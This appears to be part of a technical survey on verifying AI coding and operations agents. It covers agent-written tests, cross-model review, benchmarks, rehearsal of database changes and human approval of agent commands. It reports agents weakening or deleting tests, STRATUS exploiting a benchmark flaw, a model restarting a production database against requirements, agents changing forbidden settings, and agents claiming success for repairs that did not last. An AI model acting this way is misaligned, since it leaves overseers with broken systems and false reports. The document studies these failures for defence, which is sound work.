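A test compares what a program does with what its author expects. If one agent writes both the program and the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document archive that can process incoming mail. GPT-5.4 wrote a test that ran the mail function on two messages the program had already seen, and checked that the function returned 0 and left both messages in place. The researchers replaced the entire function with `return 0`, and the test still passed. The reference test failed on the broken version because it used situations in which the function had to do something, such as mark unread messages as read.

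Weak tests are common. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classifies 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and finds weak or no explicit checks of the result in 80.2%. Some of those changes may have been small edits to files that already had good checks. In newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

Passing an agent's own tests is weak evidence that its code is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. On the same stage of the same task, attempts passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most unsuccessful programs passed the agent's tests but failed the repository's.

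Tests that agents write for old code can do harm by protecting its flaws. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes agents that recognized a behavior as wrong and still wrote tests that required it. Such tests fail when a developer later fixes the code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports an experiment in which test-writing tools received code containing 250 past bugs but no description of them. The best existing tool exposed two of the bugs, and the researchers' own tool exposed 43.

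For a bug fix, a server can check the test itself by running it on the old code, where it must fail. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to grade agents. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), the tests in most of the agents' merged performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so those fixes would not pass this check. The rule is less useful for new features, because almost any test of a feature fails before the feature exists. For new features, the server can break the new code on purpose, as in the paperless-ngx example, and reject tests that still pass.

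Teams can also have agents write tests from a specification, a written description of what the program should do. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent with a specification detected 57 past bugs, compared with 48 for an agent without one. But in *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents that wrote checks from the specifications of 291 tasks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected correct code on 15% to 27%. A specification can also omit a relevant requirement. For example, a specification for the shop's sales report would describe the totals and the Monday email, but probably not the database permissions.

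Agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting or weakening them. OWASP recommends that the server flag any pull request that removes tests or reduces the number of checks in them.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 30% still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family tend to miss the same flaws, and that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself.

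That is a serious weakness when the flaw is a local convention, as in the online shop. A style rule derived from the five existing services would accept `shop_admin` and might flag a narrower role as inconsistent.

Models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. But some of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from code review.

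*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors when it reviewed the work in two fresh sessions. One fresh session plus one review by a model from another developer found 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model.

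The reviewer's ability also mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), where reviewers could rewrite the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failures and broke 5 working programs. When GPT-5.5 reviewed programs by Claude Opus 4.7, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A team using a weaker model as a reviewer would do better to have it report problems than change the code.

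### Flaws that the author model could have recognized

A review by the same model can still help, because models often recognize flaws they failed to avoid. Sun and colleagues found that models did so in about 70% of prompted reviews. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result for 89 programs that the researchers had mathematically proved vulnerable. The model that wrote the program identified it as vulnerable in 70 cases.

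*SPLASH* (2026) explains the gap by arguing that a model's security knowledge stays inactive while it writes code. It proposes a separate audit, in which a model reads the finished program under an instruction to review its security, and the tool measures how likely that model would be to write each token. A sharp drop in that likelihood marks a place where the model would have written something else. If a safeguard is missing, the drop appears on the line after the place where it should be, which helps locate omissions that leave no text to search for.

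Reviewing code in a fresh session may achieve little by itself. Song found no significant difference between these reviews and reviews in the original session. Hiding who wrote the code may help more, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that a model scores the same patch as more correct when the patch is presented as its own work.

Some evidence on copied flaws is encouraging. The models that Sun and colleagues tested usually recognized the flaw even with the insecure neighboring code still in their context. In ordinary work, though, most code is sound, and a reviewer has to find the flaw without raising too many false alarms.

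### Detection rates and false alarms

Four recent benchmarks test how well AI tools review code changes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Agents receive the change, its commit message and the repository, and must explain the cause of the flaw. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 changes that introduced known bugs into Python projects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compares AI tools with the comments of human reviewers, and *OpenCodeReview* (2026) also counts how many of the tools' comments match a known issue.

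| Benchmark | Reviewers tested | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Vulnerabilities | 32.5% to 78.1% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Eight agents on older models, and Gemini Code Assist | Known bugs | At most about 34% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review | Issues that people had raised | About 40% |
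| *OpenCodeReview* | Claude Code and the researchers' own tool | Known issues | 12% to 29% |

The best results in the first row are probably partly due to newer models and a narrower task, since the agents were told to look for vulnerabilities. They could also read the whole repository, whereas half of the agents tested by Pereira and colleagues saw only the changed lines. Some flaws can't be seen from those lines alone. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in isolation, made one part expect a new kind of table index, but a caller outside the changed lines still passed the old kind.

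In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but gave the wrong cause. A developer who acts on that comment may fix something harmless and consider the file checked. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities.

Automated reviewers that find more issues also tend to produce more noise. In *OpenCodeReview*, Claude Code with two of the models found 23% to 29% of known issues, but only about 8% of its comments matched a known issue. The researchers' own tool, which discards comments that the changed code contradicts, found only 12% to 20% of the issues, but 25% to 38% of its comments matched one.

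An unmatched comment can still be right. *PROBE* (2026) reports that a panel of models judged most unmatched bug reports to be valid, although the panel may share the reviewers' mistakes. Agents tended to report local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors. Some findings are clearly false alarms. Yang and colleagues also had agents review repaired versions of the changes, and the agents often wrote nearly the same finding as before the repair.

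Sensible comments can make an AI reviewer seem better at finding bugs than it is. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, yet the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. They recommend that teams test an AI reviewer on known defects before relying on it, and use it to assist people rather than to decide what to merge.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and suggests using specialized security models to make the final decision. Specialized tools have had mixed results so far. With the underlying model held constant, OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities in Yang and colleagues' study than the ordinary Codex tool did, while a security harness from Anthropic found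 7.7 points more, at a higher cost.

An AI reviewer with a 78% detection rate misses more than one vulnerability in five, too many for it to be the only safeguard. But this result doesn't show that people would do better. All 265 changes came from the projects' real histories, so developers had already let these flaws through.

### Passing tests and being acceptable to maintainers

A project's maintainers may reject code even when it is correct. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which models with high test scores often produced patches that maintainers would not accept. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure this difference. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

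One task asked for a new function to print all of a C++ program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another, a flaw the maintainer had classed as a blocker.

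The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. At its release in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. A solution that meets every blocker can still lose points for style or readability, so these scores are not the percentage of patches that were acceptable. Programs and models grade each patch against the maintainers' criteria, so the scores are also not the maintainers' own verdicts.

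Whether a project merged a change is weaker evidence of the change's quality. *Merged, Not Measured* found no association between including a test in a performance fix and getting the fix merged. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, maintainers merged 59.7% of pull requests with strong tests and 72.6% of those with weak tests. But the strongly tested pull requests were much larger and went to more popular projects. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, pull requests with strong tests were more likely to be merged.

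### Checks aimed at copied flaws

General checks examine each pull request separately. A team that has found one flaw can also search new and old code for related ones.

One check is to flag new functions that resemble a function with a known flaw. The similarity scores from *More Code, Less Reuse* could be used for this because they compare functions by meaning rather than by text. But they can't show whether the flaw is present. The safe and unsafe OpenSC routines differ by one `if` statement, so they would probably score as almost identical. A match should therefore prompt a closer look rather than block the change.

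When someone fixes a flaw, the same pull request should include a search for other code with the same problem. Under FrontierCode 2.0's criteria, if a request mentions a bug in one place, the agent should also fix the same bug in similar places. Agents often fail to do this. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a safeguard that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers, who work for the security vendor 1Password, chose complex cases, so simpler repairs may go better.

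A search for similar flaws works best when it starts from a description of the fault. For OpenSC, that might be "code that adds bytes to a path without checking its length". An agent can list every place that matches, and a developer can test each one by adapting the input that crashed the original code. In Sun and colleagues' search, nearly a third of the known flaws had similar code elsewhere in the project.

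Finally, the team can ban the pattern. In the online shop, this script rejects any new file that connects as `shop_admin`:

```bash
# known_uses.txt lists the files of the five existing services
if grep -rl 'db_user = "shop_admin"' services/ | grep -vxFf known_uses.txt
then
  echo "New services need their own database role."
  exit 1
fi
```

The script would have blocked the reporting service whether or not the agent, the tests or a second model flagged the copied line. The five old services on the list still pass, and the team removes each one when it gets its own role. None of the studies above measured how many copied flaws such rules prevent, but a rule produces the same result every time and takes almost no computing power to run.

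The script is also easy to get around. It looks for only one piece of text, so it misses a service that reads the role's name from a shared settings file. An agent could also add its own file to the list to make the check pass. OWASP recommends requiring specific reviewers for sensitive files, and the team should do this for both the script and the list.

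## Rehearsing operational changes before they reach production

The checks in the previous section examine proposed code. A command for a live system can pass all of them and still cause an outage, because its effect depends on how much data the system holds, what else is running and which other machines are connected. Before running the command, a team can compute a list of its effects, check the list against rules that forbid certain effects, and rehearse the command on a copy of the system.

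### How a valid command can stop a checkout

Suppose the online shop starts selling gift cards, and an agent proposes a new column for the `orders` table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_card boolean;
```

The command is correct and takes a few milliseconds, but it needs an exclusive lock because no other query may use the table while its structure changes. To get the lock, it must wait for every query already using the table to finish.

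| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The reporting service starts a query that reads `orders` for four minutes |
| 9:01:00 | The agent's command requests an exclusive lock and waits for the report |
| 9:01:01 | A customer's checkout tries to read `orders` and waits behind the agent's command |
| 9:04:00 | The report finishes, the command runs, and the waiting checkouts continue |

The checkout could read the table at the same time as the report, and it waits only because the request for an exclusive lock is ahead of it in the queue. For three minutes nobody can buy anything. If the checkout sends 20 queries a second and the database accepts 200 connections, the waiting queries take up every connection within about ten seconds, and then services that never touch `orders` can't connect either.

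PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), published by a company that sells tools for the PostgreSQL database, describes the same sequence. OGP's *Bumper* (2026), from a software team in Singapore's government with no stake in those tools, describes it too. It counts changes to a database's structure among the most common causes of unplanned downtime for teams that deploy continuously. A common remedy is to limit how long the command making the change may wait for its lock, say to two seconds, and to try again later.

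Traffic can also turn a setting into a fault in other ways. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a hotel-booking application a 50-millisecond timeout and set it to retry failed requests up to 30 times. Under a load of 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time made requests exceed the timeout. The application retried them all at once, and the retries kept it overloaded after the shortage had ended.

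Changing one machine can also affect the machines connected to it. Many databases have a primary, which accepts changes, and one or more replicas, which copy them and answer some of the queries. In PostgreSQL, raising the setting `max_locks_per_transaction` on the primary before raising it on a replica makes the replica stop copying changes until someone restarts the replica with a value at least as high as the primary's.

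### Plans and dry runs

The easiest way to learn more about a change is to compute its effects without making it. Terraform's `plan` command reads the configuration files, looks up the current settings of the resources it manages, and lists what it would create, change or delete. Kubernetes' command-line tool has two kinds of dry run. The client version only prints what the tool would send. The server version sends the request to the cluster, which runs its usual checks but saves nothing, so it can also catch requests that the cluster's rules forbid.

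For the shop's reporting service, shortened plans with the copied role and with a narrower one might look like this:

```
With the copied role:
+ reporting service    db_user = "shop_admin"
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.

With its own role:
+ reporting service    db_user = "reporting"
+ database user        "reporting"
+ permission           SELECT on shop.orders
+ permission           SELECT on shop.refunds
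Plan: 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The plan with the copied role shows the role's name but not that it can delete every table, because those permissions already exist and a plan lists only changes. The plan for the safer version is longer and contains two new permissions, so a reviewer who looks for new permissions would question the wrong version. A team could correct this with a small program that looks up the existing permissions of every role named in a plan and prints them next to the plan.

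Neither plan shows how long a command would wait for a lock, because computing a plan does not run the change. Some values, such as an address the cloud provider assigns, are also unknown until the resource exists.

Even a comparison can do damage if someone sets it up wrongly, as with the Prisma command that emptied a developer's live database. A program that computes plans should therefore have credentials that can't change production.

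### Rules that reject a plan

A person may overlook one line in a plan of several hundred, but a program won't. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, and this script fails if the plan would delete an Amazon database:

```bash
terraform show -json plan.out | jq -e '
  [ .resource_changes[]
    | select(.type == "aws_db_instance")
    | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) ]
  | length == 0'
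```

It also catches replacements, because each one includes a deletion.

A rule for the `shop_admin` role would also work better on the plan than on the source files. The script in the previous section missed any service that read the role's name from a shared settings file. Terraform fills in such values when it computes the plan, so a rule applied to the plan would catch those services too. It would still miss a service that gets the name from outside Terraform.

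Developers can also restrict what an agent can propose. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a repair system in which one agent diagnoses the fault with read-only access and another plans a repair using only seven kinds of action. An ordinary program then checks the repair's scope, its types of effect and any conflicts. If the program rejects the repair, the planning agent receives the rule it broke and can retry, up to three attempts in total. A third agent then reviews the accepted version. The design doesn't depend on trusting any of these agents, because no repair can run until the program has accepted it.

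Rules may add little where the system already keeps its parts separate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a very small pilot with agents that configure networks. Safer high-level commands made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they damaged neighboring networks. Agents that failed tended to give up, and the network itself kept customers separate.

All such rules apply to the command itself and take little account of the conditions when it runs. The gift-card column change doesn't delete or grant anything, so it would pass most of them. A rule could require a time limit on every lock, but whoever writes it has to know about lock queues.

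### Rehearsal on a copy

A team can find out how long a change takes and what it blocks by running it on a copy of the system. The copy has to reproduce whatever the result depends on. Adding the gift-card column takes a few milliseconds on an idle copy of the shop's database. The queue appears only if the copy is also running the Monday report and some checkouts.

Copying a large database for every proposed change would be expensive. PostgresAI sells a tool whose copies share unchanged data, so each additional copy needs little storage beyond what it changes. A copy also contains real customers' details, so the team has to protect it as carefully as the original. The team also has to isolate it from outside systems, or a rehearsal might send real emails or charge real cards.

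Like the tests, a rehearsal does not detect an over-broad permission if it only checks that the new service works. On a copy, however, the rehearsal program can run a check that would be reckless in production, logging in with the new service's credentials and trying to delete a table. It can then fail the change if the database allows the deletion.

### PostgresAI's test of separated roles

PostgresAI built a benchmark, PGAIBench, and proposed a design that combines rehearsal with separate roles.

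| Role | What it is | What it does | Can it write to production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A language model | Investigates, drafts a change and rehearses it | No |
| Auditor | An independent language model | Reviews the change and the measurements from the copy, then approves it, rejects it or sends it back | No |
| Actor | An ordinary program with fixed rules | Rehearses every step on the copy and applies the approved ones | Yes, and nothing else can |

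PostgresAI first let leading models act alone on running test clusters, each with a primary and a replica, while other queries kept the clusters under load. The models caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement not to restart the database. Three of those attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal only because they happened to hit a limit the model itself had set.

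A copy is poorly suited to catching that mistake because restarting it disturbs nobody. It also contains no record of whether the business allows the real database to restart at ten in the morning. The same gap in documentation that lets an agent copy `shop_admin` can therefore cause a rehearsal to miss the problem.

The copy was better at catching mechanical failures. Rehearsal stopped broken queries, changes that stalled on a lock, and changes that made replication hang, without relying on a model's judgment.

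PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through the whole design. Rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes (92.3%) and approved 377 of the other 378 (99.7%).

### An unused index and a small table

Some errors got past the individual safeguards, and two of them show what a rehearsal has to measure.

An index helps a database find rows without reading the whole table, but it takes up space and slows down writes, so deleting unused indexes is ordinary maintenance. PostgreSQL counts how often queries use each index, but it keeps a separate count on each machine. Grok 4.7 found indexes with no recorded use on the primary and deleted them. The replica copies every change, so it lost those indexes too, and its queries had depended on them. Checks of the primary alone found nothing wrong.

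To catch this, the rehearsal has to read the counters on every machine and run the replica's own queries. Even that can fail if the queries are rare. If the shop moved its weekly report to a replica, an hour of traffic recorded on a Tuesday would not include it.

The other error involved `SET NOT NULL`, a command that forbids empty values in a column. PostgreSQL normally checks every existing row first and blocks other use of the table during the check. GLM 5.3, acting as a reviewer, approved a change that would hold a dangerous lock in production after seeing it succeed quickly on a small table.

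If the check takes 50 milliseconds on 100,000 rows, it would take more than four minutes on 500 million at the same speed. In an example from PostgresAI, deleting a 128-row table takes milliseconds, but deleting one of more than five terabytes can stall a replica. A rehearsal report should therefore show the table's size on the copy and in production side by side. A reviewer, human or model, who sees only "passed in 50 milliseconds" may assume that production will behave the same way.

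Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake, overreacting to noisy measurements from the copy and blocking almost everything. The 99.7% approval rate in the replay must therefore depend heavily on which model acts as the Auditor.

### How much the replay can show

Thirteen harms are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If we treat them as independent, 12 of 13 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99.8%, so the design might miss anywhere from almost none to more than a third of such harms.

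In the replay, 13 of 391 changes were harmful, or about 33 in every 1,000. Two or three of those 33 would reach production at a blocking rate of 92.3%, and about 12 would at a rate of 64%. Most teams probably propose harmful changes less often than models do on tasks built to be hazardous, but the ratio between those two outcomes would be the same.

The 13 harms were probably not independent, either. Three of the breakages came from one model repeating the same mistake on one task. A check that catches this mistake once will usually catch it every time, so the three cases are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones would be. The interval therefore understates the real uncertainty.

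A more serious problem is that the replay used the same cases PostgresAI already had when it built the design. The company itself calls the result "retrospective and in-sample". Anyone who knows which 13 changes did harm can adjust the checks until they catch most of them. The interval doesn't measure how well those checks work on new kinds of harm.

The replay also took changes from models that worked alone. In real use, when an Auditor sends back a change, the Analyst will revise it and try again. Feedback may lead the Analyst to a safe version, but each new attempt gives a harmful version another chance to pass. If an Auditor misses one harmful change in 13 and its misses are independent, at least one of three harmful versions would get through about 21% of the time.

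The approval rate is also hard to interpret because the 378 other changes were "safe or unclassified". Some of them counted as correct approvals although nobody had established that they were safe.

PostgresAI has an interest in these results because it sells rehearsal on copies of a customer's data and wants one engineer to oversee 1,000 database clusters with AI's help. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company published several failures of its own approach. But an outside team should repeat the test on new cases, with the Analyst and Auditor working together from the start, before anyone relies on the 92.3%.

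### Separate roles and retries in STRATUS

The nearest academic counterpart is *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system for repairing cloud services. Its detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes changes, and a separate undo agent reverses them. STRATUS blocks irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, a request to delete a file moves it to a backup volume instead. The agents also use Kubernetes' dry run where they can.

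STRATUS rehearses changes on the system itself. The mitigation agent notes the current state, runs up to 20 commands, and compares a severity score before and after. If the score worsens, the undo agent restores the earlier state and the mitigation agent tries something else.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The full version solved nine, compared with three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. The sample is again small, but the pattern makes sense because a failed repair leaves the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The comparison measures the value of undoing and retrying, but not of separating the roles, since every version did that.

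STRATUS solved half of another set of 18 problems, from the benchmark ITBench. In eight problems, however, it exploited a flaw in the benchmark that made the simulated fault vanish when the affected program restarted. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

They also prove that the severity score never ends up higher than when the agents began. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they admit is hard in practice. It also covers only the state before and after each attempt. In one of their examples, a failed repair raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo agent restores it. Customers would have been using the service in the meantime, whereas the same failure on a copy would not have affected them.

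The score itself counts alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. A copied `shop_admin` role raises none of these, so STRATUS would accept it.

### How well operations agents do on live systems

Newer benchmarks use stronger models and more realistic faults. Clark and colleagues, who include several of STRATUS's developers, tested STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex with different models on 90 problems in running systems. The agents fixed 40.4% to 78.5% of the failures. They did well on application faults and much worse on faults in lower layers, such as the operating system.

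Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) checked repairs more strictly in *Incident-Arena*. They built 20 tasks, each with one or more faults planted in a working business application, and tested ten combinations of agent and model in 3,000 total runs. After the agent finished, they kept traffic running for three minutes. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time.

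In 782 of the failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it reported success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent made every change in the reference solution, only 59% passed. Some agents stopped while the system was still recovering, and others went on to break what they had just repaired.

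The same checks would improve a rehearsal. Keeping the copy under load for several minutes after the alarm clears, and then restarting it, would reveal many repairs that only look finished. Raising the models' reasoning effort from lowest to highest was a poor substitute. It improved the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost.

Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark on live PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. These figures don't show how many of the agents' unsafe repairs a rehearsal would have stopped.

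In *DiagDBench*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 454 database faults. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most others scored below 45. The score combines how well the database ran after the repair with a model's grade for the agent's report. Safety is one of four criteria for that grade, so a risky repair that happened to work could still score fairly well.

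Almost all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, finds the same for related practices, such as checking an agent's actions against the live system and making them reversible. A team that already rehearses its changes can gather its own evidence by comparing lock times and errors on the copy with those in production.

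## How well people review and approve what assistants propose

People still have to make some decisions after tests, scans and rehearsals. In the online shop, the tests can confirm that the reporting service works, but someone has to decide whether a sales report needs a database role that can delete every order. Whether that person notices the role depends partly on what the assistant asks them to approve.

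### A command, a plan or a pull request

An agent may present a plan before it starts, ask permission for individual commands while it works, and open a pull request when it finishes.

| Request | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | The command's text, often on one line | What it will do on this system, and how it relates to earlier steps |
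| A plan | The intended work in ordinary language | Which files and commands the agent will actually use |
| A finished pull request | Every changed line, usually with a description and test results | Why the agent made each choice, and what it left out |

A command's text gives the reviewer the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A command can also be harmful because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the approval prompt doesn't show where the file's contents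 came from.

A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, but it leaves out details. For the reporting service, a plan might propose to "connect to the database in the same way as the other services", which sounds sensible but means using the `shop_admin` role. The pull request does show the line that names the role, though it is mixed in with everything else the agent wrote. The pull request's reviewer also has more time, because nothing takes effect until the merge.

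*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of changed lines give people the most information. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command instead.

### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

*Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving requests without properly reading them, after seeing too many. Anthropic tested for it before changing Claude Code's default settings. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new default, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action.

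In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

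Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier caught alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall that large. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

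The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't explain why the testers blocked so few commands at the start. Showing people fewer prompts might therefore only keep them near 17%.

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because the project and the computer were not theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The experiment shows that people can approve obviously dangerous commands at a very high rate, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for engineers working on their own production systems.

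Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was justifying a change to its own product. It does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. If the newer version is similar, excessive blocking does not explain its high score.

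### How users respond to prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 39% of its plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

The rejected plans show that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. But a user may reject a plan because it is dull, expensive or not what they meant, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps. Measuring that would require putting a dangerous step into a plan and counting how many people object, as Anthropic did with commands.

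By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python or Node program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. For these users, automated approval replaces very little human review.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, and found it in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

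Developers describe their own habits more favorably than the experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" removed the benefit of using an agent. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 users, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

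People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny every action of a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of them described overreach. The testers in Anthropic's study had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. Clear wording, a short session and frequent problems probably all helped Yan's participants, but a team can control only the first two.

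### Reading code that nobody on the team wrote

A finished pull request gives the reviewer more information than a prompt, but also far more to read. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of whom also use them. One said a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that "there is really no way to read it." Another described a backlog of unreviewed pull requests that colleagues had produced quickly.

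*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment.

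The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat at this company. The lost comments may have been catching few flaws, or the flaws they would have caught may rarely lead to a reversal. For example, a reporting service with the wrong database role sends correct reports, so nobody has a reason to reverse or fix it. The data can't separate these explanations.

Many agent pull requests in public projects have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in popular repositories. Its counts imply that 12,975 had a recorded review and that agents were the only reviewers of 7,625 of those, so people left a review on about 5,350, or 16% of the total. Some maintainers read code without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is higher.

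Reviewers skip some types of agents' changes more often than others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. In those projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% whatever the type. The projects seem to focus their reviews where they see the most risk, and they have been reviewing a growing share of agents' work. But skipping review of tests is a poor way to save effort, because agents often write tests with weak checks, and a team that merges such a test may then rely on it to approve later changes.

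Reviewers are also gentler with agents' code than with people's. *More Code, Less Reuse* used a model to classify the emotions in review comments on Python projects. Comments on people's code showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise, while comments on agents' code were more often neutral, joyful or sad. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may also be less inclined to get angry at a program. The emotion model was trained on general English and may misclassify technical remarks, and a polite comment doesn't show that the reviewer missed a problem.

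### How often people find the faults

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted known faults in AI-written code and counted how many of them reviewers found, though several came close.

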